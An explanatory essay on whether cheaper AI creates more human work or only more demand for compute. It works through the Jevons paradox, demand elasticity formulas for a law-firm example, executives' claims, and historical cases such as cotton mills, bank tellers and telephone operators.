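# Does Cheap AI Create Work for People or Only Demand for Compute?

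## What is being claimed when people say cheap AI will create jobs?

Artificial intelligence has made some kinds of thinking work, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or summarizing a long report, much cheaper than they were a few years ago. Some economists and executives expect firms to need fewer people as a result. Others expect customers to buy so much more of the cheaper work that firms will need more people. They usually call this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that engines that needed less coal for a given job would lead Britain to burn more coal in total. People have since applied the name to computer chips and then to lawyers, and the argument has changed along the way.

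### The argument about coal

Many people in Jevons's day hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make up for a failing coal supply. Jevons replied in *The Coal Question* that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using coal economically means using less of it.

The reasoning follows Jevons's argument about coal and iron smelting. The coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tonnage each one burns. Suppose ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal. Their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers take more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the new method saves. If that did not happen within one trade, Jevons expected its progress to stimulate other trades that also burned coal.

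In Scotland, ironmasters cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. A writer on the iron trade whom Jevons quotes, though, attributed only "some part" of the trade's growth to the fuel-saving hot blast. The early steam engine shows more clearly why efficiency can raise total coal use. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's version "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." It wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it.

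Jevons left household fires, which burned about a third of British coal, out of his argument. He thought most of the coal that families saved would not be offset by greater use. So even in Jevons's original account, the paradox applies to some uses of coal but not others.

Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the *rebound effect*. Take a driver whose new car burns half as much fuel per mile. If the driver covers the same distance as before, fuel use halves. If cheaper miles tempt the driver into 30 percent more driving, fuel use falls by 35 percent instead of 50, and the missing 15 points are the rebound. Only when the driver more than doubles the distance does total fuel use go up, and that extreme case is the Jevons paradox. (Some writers use the two terms interchangeably, as *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, does.)

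Whether total spending rises or falls when a price drops depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Salt has a low elasticity, since a household would use about as much at half the price. Holiday flights have a higher one. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, halving a price raises purchases by about 41 percent and cuts total spending by about 29 percent. At 1.5, purchases nearly triple and spending rises by about 41 percent. Spending rises only if the elasticity is above one. The same threshold applies to coal if fuel is the main cost of pumping out a mine. An engine twice as efficient then halves the price of pumping, and coal use rises only if mine owners want more than twice as much pumping at that price.

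### From coal to chips

*Compute* is the chips, data centers and electricity that run AI systems, treated as an input to production, like labor. Sellers usually price AI by the *token*, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A short word like "egg" is typically one token, and a recipe is a few hundred. An *AI agent* uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools. If asked to plan a dinner party, a chatbot suggests a menu, while an agent also checks the guests' calendars and orders the groceries.

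In January 2025, American technology shares plummeted on news that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a cutting-edge chatbot at a fraction of its American competitors' cost, according to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* reports that DeepSeek planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of what the American company Anthropic charged for its model, and that the sell-off hit the chipmaker Nvidia especially hard. If good models needed so little computing, companies might not need so many chips.

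Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view. On January 27 he posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and added that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket" (Fortune, 2025).

Nadella had a commercial reason to hope for this, since Microsoft sells computing capacity. But his reasoning is close to Jevons's, in which a resource does more work per unit, the work gets cheaper, and people find so many new uses for it that they consume more of the resource. *Expert Assessment* cites Meta's earlier finding that, in its own data centers, efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and electricity demand for AI kept rising. Total spending on language models has also roughly doubled since late 2025, according to an index cited in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026), even though the price of a token has fallen more than 90 percent since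 2023. The compute claim, then, is that cheaper AI raises the total use of compute.

### From chips to lawyers

People who say cheap AI will create jobs are claiming that cheaper thinking work raises demand for the people who do it. In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the fear they are responding to, that if one programmer can now do the work of five, companies will fire 80 percent of their programmers. They argue that companies won't do this if customers want more than five times as much software once it gets cheap.

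Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has argued most often that cheap AI will create jobs. He treats a job as a bundle of separate tasks. Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer, who drafts contracts, negotiates terms, manages filings, advises clients and flags risk. In Slok's account, AI makes some of these tasks cheaper, so the price of legal work falls, the market for it expands, and the number of law firms and of people working in them grows. He expects the same in consulting and finance, and concludes that AI "is going to increase both productivity and employment".

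This mechanism is often confused with two others. The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for human work when machines take over tasks that people did, as when a supermarket installs self-checkout and needs fewer cashiers. The *reinstatement effect* is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines, as when the same supermarket starts taking online orders and hires people to pick them off the shelves. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyzed both in their 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks*. Slok's argument doesn't require new tasks. He argues that clients buy so much more legal work that the tasks AI has not taken over keep more lawyers busy than before.

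The chart of the expanding market in Slok's April 2026 note is labelled an illustration. The charts that contain data show falling unemployment among young workers and record numbers of new businesses, which Slok links to graduates founding startups. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, objects that the claim requires law and accounting firms to hire more juniors, which is different from graduates founding companies.

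Radiology is a better example. Slok (2026) points out in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* that the cost of PET, CT and MRI scans has fallen 70 percent, hospitals perform many more of them, and radiologists' employment and salaries have risen. But a doctor still had to read those scans, whereas in a law office cheap AI may do the reading itself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument at a press briefing in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and they become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

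If AI takes over 90% of a job, someone who used to spend four hours of a forty-hour week on the remaining part can spend all forty on it and produce ten times as much, provided the automated part takes none of their time. In general, automating a share *p* of the job multiplies output per worker by 1/(1 − *p*). Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. The same output then needs only a tenth of the workers, so the number of jobs holds up only if customers want ten times as much.

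Amodei has raised two reasons this might not happen. The first is that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies," as he said at the same briefing, and a system under that much strain might suffer a "big disruption". Lichtenberg explains that customers need time to discover new uses, workers to retrain, and employers to expand. The second is that the remaining 10 percent may shrink. At 99 percent automation the formula gives a hundredfold gain, but at 100 percent there is no human part left to expand. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作* ("AI will double your efficiency, but will always replace your job"), summarizes Amodei as expecting AI to first multiply what entry-level office workers get done and then replace them as automation nears 100 percent.

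### Coal or horse

Angelo states outright that labor plays the role of coal in Slok's version, and this substitution is central to the jobs claim. In Nadella's version, compute plays that role. Compute is the closer match because AI runs on it, as steam engines ran on coal, and better models use it more sparingly. *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an essay in the online magazine *Arachne*, likewise treats energy and compute as one subject of the paradox and human labor as another.

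Slok has used the name for both more human work and more machine work. In April 2026 he used it to mean more lawyers and accountants. About six weeks later, in the note on token spending, he used it to mean that companies "run more AI agents, automate more workflows and generate more code". Machines do that additional work, and the note doesn't mention workers. Both notes could be right, but the second is not evidence for the first.

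Jevons did think that labor worked like coal. Jevons grants that new machinery puts laborers out of work at first, but argues that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more employment, and gives the example of seamstresses, whose wages rose with the sewing machine. This is an analogy supported by one example, and the proof about coal does not depend on it. The blast-furnace argument holds whether each new furnace employs fifty people or none. A few pages later, Jevons expects a better engine to speed up the burning of coal, and adds that "hand labour will be still further replaced by mechanical labour". Jevons also expects farmers to give up the horse-plough for the steam-plough, which did not need a horse the way a sewing machine needed a seamstress.

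The journalist Annie Lowrey turned this into a question for workers about whether they are coal or horses. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, by the economist Brad DeLong (2026), quotes her figures that American farms used about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 700,000 a century later. DeLong adds that James Watt came up with "horsepower" to sell engines by the number of horses they could replace. He guesses that occupations that can use AI as a complement, including software engineering, will look like coal in the short to medium run, but that any bundle of tasks may become like horses in the longer run.

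Cheap AI can increase demand for compute without creating jobs for people. *The Jevons Misunderstanding*, an essay on the popular use of the term, describes the usual argument that efficiency expands demand, cheaper work creates more work, and workers will therefore be fine. The last step does not follow, because AI agents could do the additional work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds the missing condition that human skills must be necessary complements to the tasks AI takes over.

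### Where the extra dollar goes

A year before the briefing on the 10 percent, Amodei described the case in which that condition fails. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios explained that companies might stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, then replace staff with agents. Amodei described a possible result in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Demand would boom in that scenario, but many people would no longer be employed to meet it.

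Amodei has gone back and forth since. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he talked about the expanding 10 percent, and in June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*, compares these statements with the view of Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, who found no significant effect on the American labor market so far. The disagreement is partly about timing and partly about what goes into each unit of the cheaper work.

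Imagine a law firm that reviews 100 contracts a month at $1,000 each, all of it for lawyers' time, and takes in $100,000. AI lowers the price to $200. Small businesses that never used to show a lease to a lawyer start sending them in, and the firm now does 700 reviews a month and takes in $140,000. Demand is elastic, and the firm has gone from using no compute to using a lot. If each $200 review includes $150 of lawyers' time and $50 of compute, the lawyers together earn $105,000, slightly more than before. If it includes $20 of lawyers' time and $180 of compute, they earn $14,000, even though the price and the number of reviews are the same.

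When customers spend more because AI is cheap, how much of each extra dollar pays people, and how much pays for compute? Some of the money for compute also pays people, such as those who build the data centers, but seldom the lawyers.

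## When does a lower price mean more human work?

In the law firm example, the lawyers' earnings depended on how many more contract reviews clients bought and how much human time each review still took. One short formula combines these two factors.

### The condition

Call the old price of a review 1, all of it for lawyers' time. AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it at a cost *c*, counted as a fraction of what a person would cost. Lawyers still do the rest. If the firm charges what the review costs it, the new price is

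*p* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*

If AI does half the work of a $1,000 legal review at a twentieth of the cost, the review needs $500 of lawyers' time and $25 of compute, so its price falls to $525, or 52.5% of the original.

Clients respond by buying *p*⁻ᵉ times as many reviews, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5 they buy 2.63 times as many. Each review takes half the lawyers' time it used to, so the lawyers' total work is 0.5 × 2.63, or 1.31 times its old level. In general:

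human work = (1 − *s*) × *p*⁻ᵉ

compute spending = *s* × *c* × *p*⁻ᵉ

Both are multiples of the old wage bill, with hourly pay unchanged. The table uses made-up values of *c* = 0.05 and *e* = 1.5.

| Share of the work AI does | New price | Reviews sold | Human work | Compute spending | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.525 | 2.6 times | 1.31 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 0.145 | 18 times | 1.81 | 0.8 | 1.19 |
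| 99% | 0.06 | 69 times | 0.69 | 3.4 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 89 times | 0 | 4.5 | none |

The last column gives the break-even elasticity, at which the amount of human work stays the same. Setting human work equal to 1 and solving for *e* gives ln(1 − *s*) / ln *p*. When AI does 90 percent of the work, the break-even elasticity is 1.19. At an elasticity of 1.5, human work nearly doubles. At 0.5, clients buy only 2.6 times as many reviews, and human work falls to 26 percent of its old level.

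When a price falls, total spending rises if the elasticity of demand is above one, but spending on human work can still fall because part of the money now goes to compute. In the law firm example, selling seven times as many reviews at a fifth of the price implies an elasticity of about 1.21. For spending on lawyers' time to stay level, the elasticity has to be 1.18 if a review includes $150 of their time and 2.43 if it includes $20.

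### Why 90 percent and 100 percent give opposite answers

Each further task that AI takes over reduces the lawyers' time per review, but it also lowers the price, which brings in more reviews. While lawyers' time still makes up most of the price, cutting that time lowers the price almost in proportion. If demand is elastic, the number of reviews then grows enough to increase the lawyers' total work.

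When a review is almost fully automated, most of its price is compute. Raising the automated share from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the lawyers' time in each review but lowers the price by only 8 percent, because compute made up $49.50 of the $59.50 price. Sales rise 13 percent, and the lawyers' total work falls from 69 to 39 percent of its level before automation.

Human work peaks when the human share, 1 − *s*, equals *c* / ((1 − *c*)(*e* − 1)). With these numbers that is about 0.105, so AI does roughly 89 percent of the work at the peak. When AI does about 98 percent, the amount of work for lawyers is back to its starting level. At 100 percent, clients buy 89 times as many reviews and spend 4.5 times as much money, but none of it pays for a lawyer's time, and that would be true at any elasticity.

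Amodei's remark about the expanding 10 percent leaves out the cost of compute. If compute were free, human work in this example would grow to ten times its old level at 99 percent automation, then fall to zero at 100 percent. If compute costs a twentieth as much as a person, human work starts to decline earlier and falls gradually.

AI can get cheaper at the tasks it already does or learn to do more of them, and the two changes can push human work in opposite directions. In the 90 percent row, if *c* falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the lawyers' work rises from 1.81 to 2.78 times its old level. If AI instead goes from 90 to 99 percent of the tasks while *c* stays at 0.05, their work falls to 0.69 times its old level. In practice, the two changes tend to happen together.

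The value of *c* can also rise. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have climbed for things data centers need, such as memory chips. If *c* were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the lawyers' work in the 90 percent row would be 1.21 instead of 1.81.

### Do buyers get the savings, and do they want that much more?

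The example so far assumes that the firm passes all its savings on to clients. If it passes on only half, and AI does 90 percent of the work, the price falls to 0.57 of its old level instead of 0.145. Clients then buy 2.3 times as many reviews instead of 18 times as many, and the lawyers' work falls to 0.23 of its old level. To keep the lawyers' work from shrinking, the firm has to pass on about 92 percent of the savings.

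The AI company or the law firm can keep the savings instead of passing them on. For AI companies, there is some evidence from *Competition in Generative AI*, in which Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card transactions of 174 million American consumers. They found that people who pay for AI are highly sensitive to price and see the services as increasingly close substitutes, which they expect to limit what providers can charge. Nearly all of those customers were on plans costing $30 or less a month, so the result may not apply to law firms' contracts.

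Whether the law firm then lowers its own price depends on its rivals. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a better service may also draw in people who previously went without, which would help the lawyers even if the price barely moved.

The other doubt is about the table's constant elasticity of 1.5, which is hard to believe over a price drop of 85 or 95 percent. An elasticity estimated from a small price cut may not hold for a very large one. Clients are unlikely to want 69 times as many contracts reviewed, because there are only so many contracts. If they stop at ten times the old number, as buyers of cotton cloth eventually stopped wanting much more of it, lawyers have as much work as before when AI does 90 percent of each review, and a tenth as much when it does 99 percent.

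### Does each sale still need the same amount of human time?

In the formula, every review takes a fixed amount of lawyers' time once AI has taken its share, but real firms can vary the mix of people and AI. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms shift their mix from people toward AI when AI becomes one percent cheaper relative to people. In the table, this elasticity is zero.

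*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives the example of an occupation that produces reports with software and analysts' hours. If the software becomes twice as efficient and the analysts' hours stay the same, output rises 33 percent when the elasticity of substitution between software and hours is 0.5. Output rises 48 percent when the elasticity is 5, because the reports depend less on the analysts.

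In the standard theory of labor demand, when a machine input gets cheaper, firms use more human work only if the price elasticity of demand for their product is higher than the elasticity of substitution between the machine input and labor. If AI is a poor substitute for people, even a fairly weak response of demand to price is enough. But if AI can replace people easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 5, for example, the price elasticity of demand has to be above 5, and very few products come anywhere near that.

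*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers apply for positions alongside people, and its results are in line with this. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. About three-fifths of the lost human jobs came from firms hiring fewer people and the rest from layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI did about a third of the work in all of these cases. Firms put AI into new positions when they could grow and replaced existing workers with it when they couldn't. Even very elastic demand mostly saved existing human jobs, while AI took many of the new ones. These results follow from the simulation's setup and don't show how elastic real demand is.

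Automating some tasks can also help workers by giving them more time for the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) calls this the focus mechanism. The paper models jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole, as a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker's quality on each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Suppose someone splits an eight-hour day evenly over five tasks, and AI takes over three. The other two now get four hours each instead of 1.6. If AI matches the worker's old quality, output rises more than sixfold. It would rise slightly even if AI did its three tasks only 55 percent as well. This can raise the worker's pay. A lawyer who no longer reads routine clauses can spend the time on strategy, so human time per client falls by less than the formula predicts.

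A similar rule applies to how people divide their time within a job. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) show in *The Directions of Technical Change* that someone who gets better at a task spends more time on it only if the job's tasks can replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution above one. They call this "Jevons' Paradox for knowledge work". A consultant who becomes much faster at making slides will spend more time on them if slides can replace meetings. If every project needs both, the consultant will spend less time on slides and more in meetings.

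The effect can be large. If a worker who divides the day evenly between two tasks becomes ten times as productive at one, that task then takes up 82 percent of the day when the elasticity of substitution is 2, and 18 percent when it is 0.5. These figures come from the formula that Koren and colleagues use, with a middling value for how easily the worker can switch effort.

Their model also counts the time a person spends instructing AI and checking what it produces, which changes the bottom row of the table. If AI does all of the legal work but lawyers spend 2 percent of the old time checking it, the price is 0.07, clients buy 54 times as many reviews, and the lawyers' work is 1.08 times its old level. If checking takes 1 percent, their work is 0.68 times its old level. When sales grow this much, even a tiny share of work left to people has a large effect on their total work, so it matters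 why that share stays human. But more capable tools get more done per hour of supervision, so the time spent checking each review will probably shrink.

The remaining human work may not stay with the same people. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital might give one person both the consulting and the oversight of the AI, or keep them as two specialist jobs. Using a related model, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that reassigning tasks this way can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. The total amount of human work could still hold up.

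### Who is qualified for what remains?

The formula counts hours and assumes people are available to work them at the old wage. But the last 10 percent of a job may be the hardest. Suppose the only lawyers who can do that part cost twice as much per hour. In the 90 percent row, the price is then 0.245 rather than 0.145, and clients buy about 8 times as many reviews. Hours of human work fall to 0.82 of the old level, while total pay to lawyers rises to 1.65 times what it was, so fewer lawyers would work and each would earn much more.

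Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether employment in an occupation rises or falls depends on which tasks AI removes. If AI removes the simple tasks, fewer people can do the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the work, so employment rises and pay falls.

Computers took over routine work from two kinds of clerks. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

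| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, bookkeepers' combined hourly pay (headcount times hourly pay) was about 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980. Inventory clerks' combined hourly pay rose to well over twice its 1980 level, though each clerk earned less.

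To check whether this holds more widely, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations over the same years. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new. They rated the expertise each task required by its wording, since specialized tasks tend to use rare words that belong to one field. A modest rise in an occupation's expertise, a tenth of a standard deviation, went with pay growing about 2 percent more per decade and employment about 5 percent less. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks also gained workers.

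The paper's model is built on the assumption that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above one, so in the model bookkeepers dwindled because too few people were qualified. The paper acknowledges that customers may instead have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Training more bookkeepers would help only if there is a shortage of them.

Telephone operators, office machine operators, and two kinds of factory machine operators declined so steeply that Autor and Thompson also did their analysis without them. In their model, every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines can't do, and these four did not fit. They look more like the bottom rows of the first table, though Autor and Thompson think trade also contributed.

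Taxi driving is Neil Thompson's example of an occupation that lost its expert part. Drivers once needed to know the streets. GPS removed that need, which, Thompson told MIT Sloan, led to "lower wages, but many more drivers." There is early evidence of something similar with generative AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, in which wages for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI rose slightly in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

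### Why exposure scores can't predict jobs

News stories about AI and work often rank occupations by *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or already does. The best-known measure comes from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, which found that about 19 percent of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. Yank-Jacobs (2026) explains in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that a task counts as exposed if AI can speed it up by 50 percent or more, even if AI can't do the task by itself.

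Even a perfect exposure score would give only *s*, and the other numbers in the formula can change whether human work grows or shrinks. With AI doing 90 percent of the work, the lawyers end up with 1.81 or 0.26 times as much work as before, depending on the elasticity, and the score is the same in both cases. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give another example, in which an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks. Employment grows if the lost tasks were the expert ones, and stays flat or shrinks if they were the simple ones.

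The economists Imas and Shukla argue in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the number of tasks in a job also matters. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the employer saves some of that person's time. If it is the last task that needs a person, the employer saves the whole salary, so it has much more reason to automate. Imas and Shukla therefore worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure to AI. Long-haul truckers mostly do one task, driving, and companies are already running self-driving trucks on some routes. A consultant's job combines at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another.

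A reader commented on the essay that if employers hold off until only one task is left, workers in complicated jobs, such as the consultants, may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Human work follows a similar path in the free-compute case above, rising until near the end and then dropping to nothing.

Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude that indices which add up the risk to each task will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compared six earlier projections, found marked differences between them, and averaged several, including its own. Some of the projections use ratings of tasks by people or by AI, others count what users ask chatbots to do, and one matches the text of patents to job descriptions. None of these methods can measure how many more reports or contracts customers would buy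 at a fifth of the price.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) splits the effect of a firm's adopting AI into a productivity effect across the whole firm and changes in which tasks each type of worker does. These roughly match the two halves of the formula, the growth in sales and the human share of each sale.

Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data, Yank-Jacobs reports. Demand elasticities would be a good place to start, since Imas and Shukla name demand as one of the two things that decide whether exposure helps or hurts workers. Economists would need to measure them for many products, because an estimate for contract review can't be applied to bookkeeping or software, and to keep measuring as prices fall. The card data that Egan and colleagues used show that this can be done for a consumer product with a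 posted monthly price. It is harder for legal work, where each job differs a little and firms rarely publish what they charge.

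## Which past cost collapses put more people to work?

Long before AI, the prices of some goods fell by well over 90 percent, and governments counted the workers in those industries as prices fell. Cotton cloth has one of the longest records. Employment in American cotton mills grew for about a century and then nearly disappeared, so both sides of the argument about AI can find support in this history.

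### Cotton cloth

American mills began using power looms in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, the amount of cotton cloth a worker made in an hour rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. If they had kept buying the same amount, about 29 of every 30 jobs would have disappeared. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found the same early job growth in steel, after the Bessemer process reached America in 1856, and in cars, after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913.

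The number of production workers in American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Employment in steelworks fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of this, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Better machines and cheaper goods, which had accompanied hiring in the previous century, now accompanied layoffs.

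One common explanation is that people got richer. The *income elasticity* of a good is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when their income rises by one percent. For necessities such as food and clothing it is usually below one, so a family that doubles its income doesn't double its spending on shirts. Bessen doubts that rising incomes are the full explanation. Cloth would have had to change from a luxury in the nineteenth century to a necessity in the twentieth, and the theory doesn't explain why. Prices also changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while the price of cotton cloth, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a thousandfold.

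### Why the same trade gains jobs and then loses them

Bessen's explanation starts with how people use cloth. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to its owner, while curtains are worth having only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, people can't afford most uses of it, and each price cut adds many new ones. Once they can afford nearly every use, further price cuts add few.

Suppose a town has 100 possible uses for cloth, each requiring one bolt, with values spread evenly from zero to $100. At $90 a bolt, people buy ten and spend $900. At $50, they buy 50 and spend $2,500. At $10, they buy 90 and spend $900 again. If all the money goes to weavers at a constant hourly wage, the hours of weaving nearly triple and then fall back to their original level, although people now buy nine times as much cloth.

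The turning point is $50, where the price elasticity of demand passes through one. Bessen proves that several common patterns of value, including the bell curve, have such a turning point. In the model, when output per hour rises by one percent, employment changes by the elasticity minus one, in percent. Each such gain increased jobs by 1.13 percent at cotton's 1810 elasticity of 2.13, but reduced them by 0.98 percent at an elasticity of 0.02.

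| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these very rough estimates, though the curves behind them fit each industry's history closely. A curve fitted to nearly two centuries of cotton data can't show how far along a similar curve contract review is today. But it does suggest that demand should be elastic where many people go without something because of its price, as small businesses that never show a lease to a lawyer seem to.

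In the model, faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic, so rapid change is not a threat by itself. But it also brings the turning point sooner. Cotton took generations to reach that point. If a trade's price fell as fast as the price of a token, which has dropped by more than 90 percent since 2023, the trade would move from the $90 end of the town's demand to the $10 end in about three years.

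In this model, workers receive the whole price of cloth, so their hours rise and fall with total spending on it. Lawyers' hours would follow spending on contract reviews less closely, because part of that spending pays for compute.

Even when the number of jobs grew, the new jobs didn't always go to the people who had done the work before. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn at first raised the numbers and earnings of hand-loom weavers, because weaving was still done by hand. Power looms then replaced several hundred thousand of these skilled weavers with a smaller number of workers, who were paid less and worked in dangerous conditions (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024). The hand-loom weavers' real wages more than halved in the years after 1806.

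### Bank tellers and bookkeepers

Cash machines reached American banks in the 1970s, and their number grew quickly from the mid-1990s, to about 400,000. They did two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and taking deposits. The number of tellers still grew, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016).

*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives two reasons why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers' jobs. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The remaining tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts, which customers preferred to discuss with a person they knew.

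This case is only modest evidence that automation creates jobs, though people often cite it as proof. With 43 percent more urban branches and thirteen tellers in each, those branches employed about 7 percent fewer tellers than before, so they don't account for any of the growth. The extra 50,000 jobs came over thirty years in which the whole workforce grew much faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it. States and Congress were also lifting limits on where banks could open branches, which would have led to more branches even without the machines. Still, banks automated a large part of the job and tellers did not disappear.

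The number of tellers fell later, for a different reason. The chief economist of the fund manager Vanguard writes in Fortune (2026) that the cash machine automated a task, while mobile banking, from around 2010, automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Counts of tellers vary, but the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. There were 339,200 tellers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The bureau projects another 13 percent fall by 2035, partly because a teller on a video screen can serve several branches at once.

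After spreadsheets reached office computers around 1980, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell, as Autor and Thompson's figures showed, while the number of accountants grew. Clerks had spent their days mostly on calculations that the software now did. Accountants used the results to advise clients, and could now rework a budget in minutes when a client asked what would happen if sales fell. Spreadsheets were one of several causes, since payroll and accounting programs arrived in the same years.

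A small precedent comes from law firms, which have for years used electronic discovery software to search through documents before a trial. Bessen notes that employment of paralegals, who used to do much of that searching, rose as the market for this software boomed.

### Farm workers, telephone operators and horses

About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 percent do now, though the country grows far more food. Bessen reports that output per worker in corn, oats and wheat rose by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year in the second half of the nineteenth century, slower than the 3 percent in cotton textiles. Yet farming's share of employment was already falling while the mills were hiring. The difference was in how much more customers bought as prices fell, since people who already have enough bread don't eat three times as much when its price falls by two-thirds.

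Telephone operators lost their jobs even though demand for phone calls kept growing. In 1920, operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, introduced dial phones and machines that connected calls automatically. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched with cities that hadn't, using company archives and thousands of local newspaper stories to date each switch. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

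| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 among them | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Switchboard operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

The national number of telephone operators kept rising until 1930, when about a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. So many people were getting telephones that the exchanges still without dials needed more operators, so the national total didn't show the jobs lost at exchanges that had switched.

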